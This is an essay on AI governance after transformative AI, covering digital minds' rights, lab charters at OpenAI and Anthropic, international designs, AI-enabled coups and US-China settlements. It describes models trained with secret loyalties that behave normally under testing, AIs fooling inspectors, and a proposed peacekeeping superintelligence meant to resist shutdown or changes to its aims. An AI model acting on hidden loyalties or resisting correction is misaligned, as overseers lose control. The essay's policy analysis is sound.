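If people neglect minds that matter, a company might run a billion digital workers that suffer during training and then deny it because the company trained them to. Its customers would see cheap, cheerful service. The harm could be very large before anyone had good evidence of it, and by then much of the economy might depend on these workers. MacAskill thinks neglect is the more likely mistake, given how people have treated beings unlike themselves. Caviola and Saad's respondents also expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare.

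The opposite mistake would be to grant rights to systems that feel nothing. A right to continued existence could stop a developer from shutting down a dangerous AI, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) warns that granting such rights indiscriminately could eventually threaten humanity's survival. Companies might also blame their AIs for harm the companies caused. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give 99.99 percent of all resources to the supposed super-beneficiaries, which would be a disaster if they had no experiences.

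Behavior is a poor guide to whether people are granting AIs too much moral status or too little. The philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot should have moral status if it consistently behaves like a being that has it. That test works badly if companies can train an AI to plead for its life or to deny having feelings, depending on which is more profitable. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a realistic chance of consciousness is enough for moral consideration, and that people should accept a duty to give it to some AI systems by 2030.

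A small chance that digital minds are conscious is a good reason to give them cheap protections, but a much weaker reason to give them political power, which may be harder to take back. If a ban on tormenting AI turned out to protect nobody, it would waste some money until a legislature repealed it. But digital minds with the vote might be able to block the repeal of their own voting rights, even if they turned out to feel nothing.

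## Who should govern the first organization that controls transformative AI?

If one organization's AI became powerful enough, that organization's board might make the rules instead of the legislature, including rules on the rights of digital minds. MacAskill makes this argument in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

Anyone who builds superintelligence and makes it obedient must decide whom it obeys. They can write a long set of rules for it, but no rules cover every case, so somebody must decide the remaining cases and have the power to amend the rules. The natural choice is the organization's governing board. If AI then does more than 99 percent of the world's work, or gives the organization a decisive advantage in some other way, whoever directs the AI can direct everyone else, so for a time the board decides what happens to the world. It might give power back, for example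 by handing the model to elected leaders, but only if it chose to. The board's rules on voting and dismissal, which lawyers may have written for a software company, would then work as something like a world constitution.

The early steps are close to what AI companies already do. OpenAI has a "model spec" for its models and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude, and each company decides when to revise its own document. The doubtful step is one organization getting far ahead of all the others.

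### How far ahead is far enough?

No lab had a commanding lead in late 2026. On October 28, a Google model took first place in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By November 17, Anthropic was first and OpenAI second. Labs have stronger models they have not released, so these rankings may not show the true gaps between labs.

A short lead in time could become a large lead in ability once AI takes over AI research. Suppose two labs automate their research three months apart, and the first doubling of software performance takes each of them three months. If every later doubling also takes three months, the leader's software stays twice as good as the follower's. If each doubling instead takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the leader finishes its ninth doubling after about eleven months. The follower has not quite finished its fourth by then, so the leader's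 software is more than thirty times as good. The gap stops growing if a shortage of chips or slow experiments hold back progress, and it disappears if the follower steals the leader's model.

The companies take this possibility seriously. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate ranges from several months to several years.

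Even a thirtyfold lead in software would not by itself make an organization a world government. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that a private company is the least likely kind of organization to become one, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A national project would face resistance only from foreign governments, which might threaten war or cut off the supply of chipmaking equipment. A group of governments that included the chipmaking countries would face the fewest obstacles.

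The argument is therefore weaker for today's leading companies than for the public bodies that might replace them. But a company's charter could still matter a great deal, because a government that seized a lab in a hurry might keep the lab's chain of command and put its own official at the top.

### What the charter has to settle

A lab might have seven directors, a chief executive and an obedient AI that does most of the work, with a charter its founders wrote when it was an ordinary software company.

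If the charter does not specify whose instructions the AI should follow, the AI will follow whoever set it up, probably the chief executive and a few engineers. The directors can pass resolutions, but the AI has no reason to treat them as orders. A rule that the AI must obey the board fixes this only if the rule is hard to change. Otherwise, four directors on a board of seven could vote to make the AI obey only them, and the other three would have no AI to help them object.

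The board also needs to see for itself how people use the AI. If every report passes through the chief executive, he could set a thousand copies to work on keeping his job, and the directors would see only higher computing costs. If they found out and dismissed him, he would, unlike most dismissed executives, stay in charge until someone withdrew his authority over the AI. Because the system works much faster than people, it could do a lot for him within hours. The charter therefore has to name someone who can cut off his access without his cooperation.

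If the charter has no date for handing power back, the directors can keep it year after year without having to seize it. Meanwhile, people outside the lab become less and less able to make them stop.

### OpenAI's charter under pressure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors' duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff and investors had no formal power to overturn the decision, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within days. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review later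 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could quit, which obedient AI workers can't do. If AI had been doing the work and answered to the board, the dismissal would probably have held. If it had answered to Altman, he could have ignored the board without needing employees' support. So the charter's first blank, which specifies whose instructions count, becomes far more important as AI replaces staff. Whether losing the staff's veto is bad depends on who is in the right. In 2023 the employees protected a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares, but employees at another company might stop a dangerous chief executive.

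OpenAI then set out to change the charter. An early plan would have left the nonprofit handing out grants, with little control over the business. The state attorneys general had leverage because they oversee charities, and OpenAI wanted assurance that they would not object. The California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation that ended in concessions from OpenAI.

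Under the October 2025 settlement, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it and can appoint and remove every director. Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. This charter is much stronger than the one OpenAI first proposed, and the nonprofit might not have got it if outside officials had been unable to withhold their consent.

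The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI could make it reluctant to use these powers. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Halting an important release could cost it far more than it gives away. Selling its shares would reduce that conflict, and a special share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole stake, as Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

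The other is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the settlement. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that two bank chiefs had joined OpenAI's boards in July, ahead of a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

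The safety committee also depends on employees to tell it about problems. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI fired them from its safety staff without warning and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they deny being the source of a press leak. But if they are right about the fear, the committee could fail to learn when it needs to use its formal powers, even if it keeps all of them.

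### Four designs compared

The current design is a company under a nonprofit or trust. The main alternatives are a national project, a multilateral body modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat, and a company that sells shares to the whole world.

| Design | Owners | Who votes | Main safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | Investors, staff and the Foundation (26%) | The Foundation appoints every director | A committee that can halt releases | Most Foundation directors also run the company |
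| Trust control (Anthropic) | Founders, staff, business partners and the public | Founders have 50.1% of most shareholder votes; the trust picks four of seven directors | Trustees with no financial stake | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| National project | The state | Citizens, through elections | Courts, legislators and the next election | Secrecy and a single chain of command |
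| "Intelsat for AGI" | Member states and investors | States, in fixed shares (52% for the US) | Two-thirds rules and shared kill switches | The strongest member may stop complying |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, by class of share | Property law and government regulation | Votes follow wealth, and the host state can seize the company |

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how two shares control most of its votes. The seven co-founders jointly own the first, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters and no right to profits. They could therefore give away nearly all their wealth without losing control. If most of them cannot agree, this share follows the votes of the public, and it lapses after the group has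 had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The second share, which never expires, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose four of its seven directors.

The trust's majority was fragile before the listing, because a single vacancy could end it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October, which left three directors it had chosen and three it had not. The chief executive could break a tie.

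The trust agreement is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how trustees might lose their powers. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Frazier has seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

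#### A national project

MacAskill and Hadshar think the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer public control. Companies designed their governance for running businesses, and nobody has tested it on political power. A company's AI will answer by default to the chief executive or the board, and a clever chief executive could outwit the board or start ignoring it. Democratic governments have at least some record of restraining their leaders. If the state is likely to step in anyway, planning for that early would also be better than improvising during a crisis.

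But the usual checks may not reach a secret project. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. A national AGI project would put the most capable AI under the same person who commands the army. If the project were American, about 96 percent of the world's people would have no vote in choosing that person.

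#### A multilateral body

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite network. MacAskill and Hadshar describe its rules in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the network. The United States had 60.1 percent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without its support. On fourteen important kinds of decision, it also needed 12.5 percent from other members, which required some European support. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

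The United States got these terms quickly by agreeing that they would be temporary. Members began negotiating permanent rules in 1969, the year the network reached global coverage. The United States gave up some control on schedule when the new rules took effect in 1973, since they capped its vote at 40 percent and took management of the system away from an American company.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts the model and proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that cooperate with the project, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. The project would hire one or more companies to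 build the AI, and members would agree not to train rival frontier models.

An ordinary decision would need a simple majority, so the United States could make it alone. A change to the AI's basic aims, or a decision to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. It would then have enough votes by itself, but would still have to persuade five of the other eight founders.

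Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches and hold part of the encrypted model. The interim rules would end five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Without the fixed date, the project could keep its powers by denying that it had built AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar would also fix each country's voting share, so that no government could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

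The hardest problem is making the United States comply after the project succeeds. It accepted a smaller share of Intelsat partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink. Its lead in AI might grow instead, which would give it less reason to negotiate in 2045. Kill switches would not help if it had secretly built data centers without them. Intelsat also gave no member the means to disarm the others, whereas superintelligence might. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, but worries that it could be slow, badly run, or concentrate too much power. China could join later but would not be a founder, so rivalry between states would remain.

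#### Open global investment

Bostrom would keep AI development in companies but let people and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States, buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalize them. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would then have a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights, and rival states would have something to lose by sabotaging them. Bostrom's strongest practical argument is that company law already exists, whereas governments might need years to agree on a treaty.

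Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned at all would score 0.96 worldwide, while he estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, though taxes on the companies might widen it. These figures measure only ownership, and control can be much more concentrated.

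Bostrom gives the example of a company with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If the founders held one share in every thousand, all top-class, and everyone else held bottom-class shares, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,999 votes. They would control the company while receiving only 0.1% of its profits. Anthropic's listing has a similar effect, since the public can buy shares and benefit from the company's gains but cannot outvote the founders.

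A company could discourage seizure by placing data centers in several countries. Bostrom also suggests hardware that runs only while enough foreign governments send it signed messages. No single government could shut it down, which is an improvement on giving every member a kill switch. He concedes that governments would still be tempted to nationalize AGI companies, because the companies would be enormously rich, employ few people and be blamed for lost jobs. He intends the model only for the period before superintelligence. He expects better arrangements to become clearer later, with AI advice, but gives no date or procedure for shareholders to hand over power.

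### Three routes to a coup

All four designs fail if a few people can use the AI for their own ends. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen.

A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself rather than to an institution. For example, a president might order that military robots follow his commands whatever the courts decide. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several companies and give more than one branch oversight of it. As with AI soldiers after a lost election, whether obedience helps or hinders the leader depends on whether the AI answers to him personally or to an office with legal limits.

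Secret loyalties are harder to notice. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its official principal. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass on the loyalty, and armies and ministries might later adopt systems that all answered to the same person. An official who tested such a model on ordinary work would see nothing wrong, because the model would act on its secret loyalty only at the right moment.

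The remedies are independent audits, thorough testing, and security strict enough that no senior executive can alter a model alone. Better techniques for making AI obedient would help an insider as much as anyone, since they can also make a model secretly obey someone. But a lab that already had a trustworthy, obedient model could use it to search training data and code for signs of tampering, a search that would be an enormous job for people.

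In the third route, a few people at a lab or in a government could take power without changing the AI's loyalties. They would need exclusive access to the organization's best model, which they could have plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons. They would once have needed many human experts for this, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist. An AI that obeys whoever is logged in removes that obstacle. The proposed remedies are to share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, tell outsiders what the models can do, and monitor how insiders use them. An obedient AI would make this route harder if it had standing instructions to record every request and require several people's approval for dangerous ones, and if no single user could cancel those instructions.

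Rules against helping with coups will sometimes force the AI to judge who is breaking the law. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be president and order the AI to stop the other's coup. If the AI picked a winner, it would be deciding who governs. The charter could instead require it to keep hospitals and power stations running, refuse military orders from both claimants, and wait for a named court to rule. The charter's drafters would have to write that rule and choose the court before either claimant had a reason to object.

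## Could states reach a lasting settlement after transformative AI?

Even if a country governs its AI well, its rivals may fear how it will use that AI. They could fight to stop the leading country, or agree with it to share power and resources before any country gets too far ahead.

Both sides would gain a lot from agreeing. Suppose AI will make the world economy a thousand times larger, and the United States has an 80 percent chance of beating China in a contest for all of it. If the United States accepts a sure 80 percent instead, it gets 800 times what the whole world produces today. It could compete for the other 200 only by accepting a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. Few people would take that gamble, because 800 world economies would already pay for nearly everything they want. A leader who wanted as many galaxies as possible to follow his ideology might value the last fifth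 as much as the first, and so be indifferent between the sure share and the gamble. But even he would prefer the sure share if the contest might destroy part of the prize.

### Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In his model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. A then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. These are their fallback outcomes, or what each gets if negotiations fail. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. The width of that range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from fighting.

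The range of settlements both sides would accept can vanish if they disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A demands a share of at least 0.6 and B concedes at most 0.5. They could compare evidence, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength or to hide a weapon that works only by surprise.

A shift in power can also break the deal, even when both sides see it coming. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, but A's chance of winning will soon rise to 0.9. B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting now. If B waits, A will expect 0.8 from a war, so it will leave B at most 0.2. B may therefore attack now. A would much rather promise B 0.4 forever than fight today, since A also expects only 0.4 from a war now. But B has no reason to believe the promise unless A can bind itself, because A will soon be strong enough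 to break it.

A could try compensating B before the shift. If a quarter of the total value came before the shift, A could give B all of it. B would then have 0.25 plus up to a fifth of the remaining 0.75, for a total of up to 0.4. But after transformative AI, nearly all the value would come after the shift, so A would have too little to give B beforehand.

### How AI changes the bargain

Power usually shifts between states over decades, and the declining state can win concessions along the way. An intelligence explosion might produce a shift as large within a year. A government might then have to choose between war and permanent weakness before its own analysts agreed on what was happening.

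AI also makes strength easier to hide, because satellites can count missile silos but can't detect a better training method. A state that demonstrates a new cyberweapon to impress its rival also shows the rival which flaw to fix. Verification could still improve in some ways, because training a leading model takes many chips, and an AI inspector might search a secret site and report only whether it broke the rules, though other AIs could look for ways to fool the inspector.

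AI could make war more or less damaging to the states that fight it. If robots do the fighting and sabotage can disable data centers without killing anyone, war becomes less damaging and more tempting. New biological weapons would make it more damaging. In the second example, if each side's losses from war were 0.25 instead of 0.1, B would expect 0.25 from attacking and might get as much as 0.35 by waiting, so it would have much less reason to attack. AI might also solve the underlying problem by enforcing a treaty that A could not later break.

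### A deal to slow down

Another way to prevent the war is to slow the rise in A's chance of winning. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario whose epilogue contains the scheme for dividing galaxies, takes roughly this approach. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains the main stages.

| Period | What the two governments do |
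|---|---|
| About 2029 | Declare their chips, pause new training and negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Allow training in monitored data centers, under a limit on ability that both raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Stop at AI about as good as the best human experts, and use it for research on alignment |
| About 2040 | Give AI they have come to trust the final say over nuclear weapons, then allow superintelligence |

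The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and sales records could help trace others. The scenario estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of them. The chips they found would move to licensed sites open to the other side's inspectors. By the scenario's calculation, a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates in an 80,000 Hours interview that the monitoring equipment would initially cost under $10 billion (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

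Companies would also have to publish their training methods, though not their finished models. Rivals could then catch up, and anyone could spot dangerous research. To discourage either side from breaking out of the deal, China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's army could easily reach them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes the scenario's reasoning that if the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips rather than let the rival capture them. Both would then be roughly back where they started.

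Kokotajlo gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors see about a 48 percent chance that the deal would break down or be badly weakened in its first decade, or about 6 percent a year. The record of arms control partly supports this caution. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years.

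Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a deal that collapses could be worse than no deal at all. The plan holds back software while the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the scenario's own estimate, each tenfold increase in chips makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

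Davidson also doubts that anyone would carry out the mutual destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side dares to strike first, but here the same caution would protect a cheat. If America cheated, China would know that destroying America's data centers meant losing its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests having reliable AI systems carry out the bombing without human approval. He leans toward a different plan that would stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. That would make monitoring software leaks more important, but it would be easier to reverse, because governments can add chips later and would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

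The plan offers little guidance on how the two governments would settle ordinary disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi gives in. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign treaties largely to replace this sort of contest. A state would want to know how disputes would be settled before it put its economy at a rival's mercy. In a reply to the review, one of the scenario's authors writes that even a deal without a dispute procedure would improve on the present, and invites better proposals.

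Friedman objects to how the deal would divide the gains. Sharing research would let Chinese companies catch up, which makes the deal attractive to Chinese leaders and hard for American leaders to accept. A deal that kept America's lead would look like containment to Chinese leaders. Inspectors can detect cheating, but they cannot give a state a reason to stay in the deal once its power has grown. An American president also cannot commit the country alone, because the Senate has to approve treaties and private companies own the data centers.

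Much of the case for the plan also rests on a shared fear of losing control of AI. Some who share that fear think the plan does not go far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, would rather shut down frontier development entirely, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. If developers do learn to make AI obedient, the fear of losing control fades and the two governments lose their main common interest. They would still have reason to fear war and each other's power, but the side in the lead would have less reason to wait.

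### What inspectors would have to check

MIRI has published its own draft agreement, with stricter rules and more detail on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

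To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, spies and informants. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. At first they would work there in person, because nobody has yet built tamper-proof monitoring into the chips.

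Counting chips would not be enough for long. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that now needs the banned amount of computing would need only a hundredth as much in a little over four years, and anyone could then do it without permission. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Plan A would instead publish the research. Restrictions on research would also be much harder to verify than limits on chips, because ideas don't take up space or use electricity.

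Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers and that inspections could leak secrets. They think the alternative is worse, because a handful of people at one company might otherwise control superintelligence.

A settlement meant to last beyond the first years would need to cover industry as well as AI. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. After ten years, the United States would have pulled ahead by a factor of nine without breaking any rule about AI. Plan A deals with this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

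### A superintelligence that only keeps the peace

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the essay with the imaginary treaty of 1700, starts from the assumption that developers can build AI they trust. Its proposal is that the leading powers jointly build a superintelligence whose main job is to keep the peace. They would first write down its duties, then watch its training closely enough to be sure that nobody had given it a secret loyalty. The main duties would be to:

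- stop invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, leaving ordinary crime to national governments;
- prevent or inspect any rival superintelligence, while improving itself so that it can safely allow others to become more capable;
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through the agreed procedure;
- block early claims to space and permanent dictatorships enforced by AI;
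- prevent extortion when states negotiate.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the night watchman AI would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. A panel could settle unclear cases, as courts do when they interpret laws, or the AI could work out what such a panel would have decided.

Changing the night watchman's duties, or retiring it, would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rule would not name the United States or China, because they may not matter much in a hundred years, so somebody would have to define a major power. Military strength would be an odd test in a world where nobody could use it. The consensus rule would also give each major power a veto, so a power that benefited from a flaw in the original duties could block its correction.

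The night watchman would solve B's problem in the second example, since B would no longer have to fear A's growing army. But it would also take away what A expected to gain. As one reader of the essay objects, a ban on war changes what every party can expect if talks fail, and that largely determines who gets what in a settlement.

Suppose the fallback is today's even split, which gives A 0.5. A expects 0.4 if B attacks now and at least 0.8 if B lets it grow, so A will accept 0.5 only if it thinks B is more than 75 percent likely to attack. B could offer A as much as 0.6 and still get the 0.4 it expects from fighting. A would accept that offer only if it thought an attack more likely than not, so a leader that doubts that its rival will attack will refuse even the rival's best offer. Once the shift is over and B can no longer do much harm, B has little to bargain with.

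A country that expects to grow stronger might object even to a fallback based on existing borders and property. Because no one owns space yet, the parties might have to settle some of the hardest questions about it before they built the night watchman, though the essay proposes leaving those questions until later.

Another reader doubts that states need a superintelligence to enforce a treaty. States can already threaten to punish violations, even with nuclear weapons, yet powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial judges. That may be partly because a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the violation is small. A superintelligent night watchman could stop a small violation without starting a war. If China and the United States could not trust a single system, the essay suggests that a Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone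 else. Nobody could then settle a disagreement between the two systems.

### Who gets a seat

States are likely to disagree over Taiwan, among other things. The essay says that the other powers might have to let China invade the island to get China's agreement, though it calls this regrettable. Such a deal would depend on Taiwan's factories, which make most of the world's advanced chips, but Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations and most governments do not recognize it as a state. Its 23 million people could lose their independence.

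Both proposals to slow AI down start with the United States and China. MIRI's draft gives control to an executive council of the two countries, which could admit others. In Plan A, the rest of the world joins as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. He argues that no other country could do much with AI anyway.

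Friedman thinks this underrates the countries that supply the chip industry. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make things that the two powers need, and these suppliers would ask for security guarantees, technology or exemptions in return. But their leverage may not last, because a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese factory is worth much less in a negotiation once robots can build chip factories anywhere. These countries would do best to trade their leverage early for something permanent, such as votes or a fixed share of the gains.

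Countries with neither chips nor advanced AI have almost nothing to threaten others with, so in Fearon's model they would get close to nothing without a deal. They would depend on the generosity of powerful states. That might still bring them a lot, since 1 percent of a world economy a thousand times larger than today's would be ten times what the whole world produces now. But the powerful states could stop giving at any time unless the treaty required them to continue.

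Some people have no state to represent them. Tens of millions of Kurds live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and a treaty that gave each state a share would give them nothing directly. People under a dictatorship would be in a similar position if their ruler kept the country's share for himself. Giving shares to individuals would help both groups, provided their governments could not take the shares away. People not yet born and digital minds would have no delegates either. The signatories could set aside part of the gains for them, but would then have to decide who would manage it.

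### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have begun to talk, mostly about avoiding accidents. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the American name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

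Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under Fearon's model, a state would behave this way if it thought it was pulling ahead and did not fear an attack. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert. Without shared rules, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

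Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before they met. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

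None of this limits how fast either country's AI can grow, so it does not address the shift in power, but it could make an accidental war less likely. It is also close to the modest start that Friedman recommends, which includes crisis hotlines, common tests for dangerous abilities and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. He would also offer some relief from export controls in return for cooperation, but the United States has moved in the other direction.

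The pledge on military decisions could later become an obstacle. Plan A ends with AI having the final say over nuclear weapons, Davidson suggests letting AI destroy data centers without human approval, and the night watchman would disarm an invading army on its own authority. To adopt any of these, the United States and China would have to drop or rewrite the pledge their leaders have just made.

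## What changes when AI can enforce a promise forever?

The promises that Trump and Xi have made about AI will last only as long as both governments want to keep them. Inside a country, if someone breaks a contract and loses in court, the state can seize their property because it is stronger than they are. No institution has that power over the United States or China. They keep promises to each other out of self-interest, or fear of retaliation or a bad reputation, and those motives weaken once one side no longer needs the other.

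AI enforcement could replace the motives that now lead governments to keep their agreements. If police, soldiers and officials were AI systems that carried out an agreement, a government that changed its mind would have nobody to help it break it. The same technology could hold a country to its constitution even if every later generation wanted to change it.

### An AI whose goal is the constitution

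Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to its founding aims indefinitely. A country's founders might, for example, use it to try to guarantee elections forever. MacAskill restates the argument in four steps in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

1. They train an AI to understand the constitution, and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
2. They give the AI the means to enforce it. The AI could run the country itself. Or the founders could build every police and military robot to obey the constitution, take disputes to the AI, and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
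3. They store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. They arrange for the original AI to be reloaded regularly, to check that the working AIs still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Such an AI obeys the instructions its principals gave at the founding and refuses the ones they give later.

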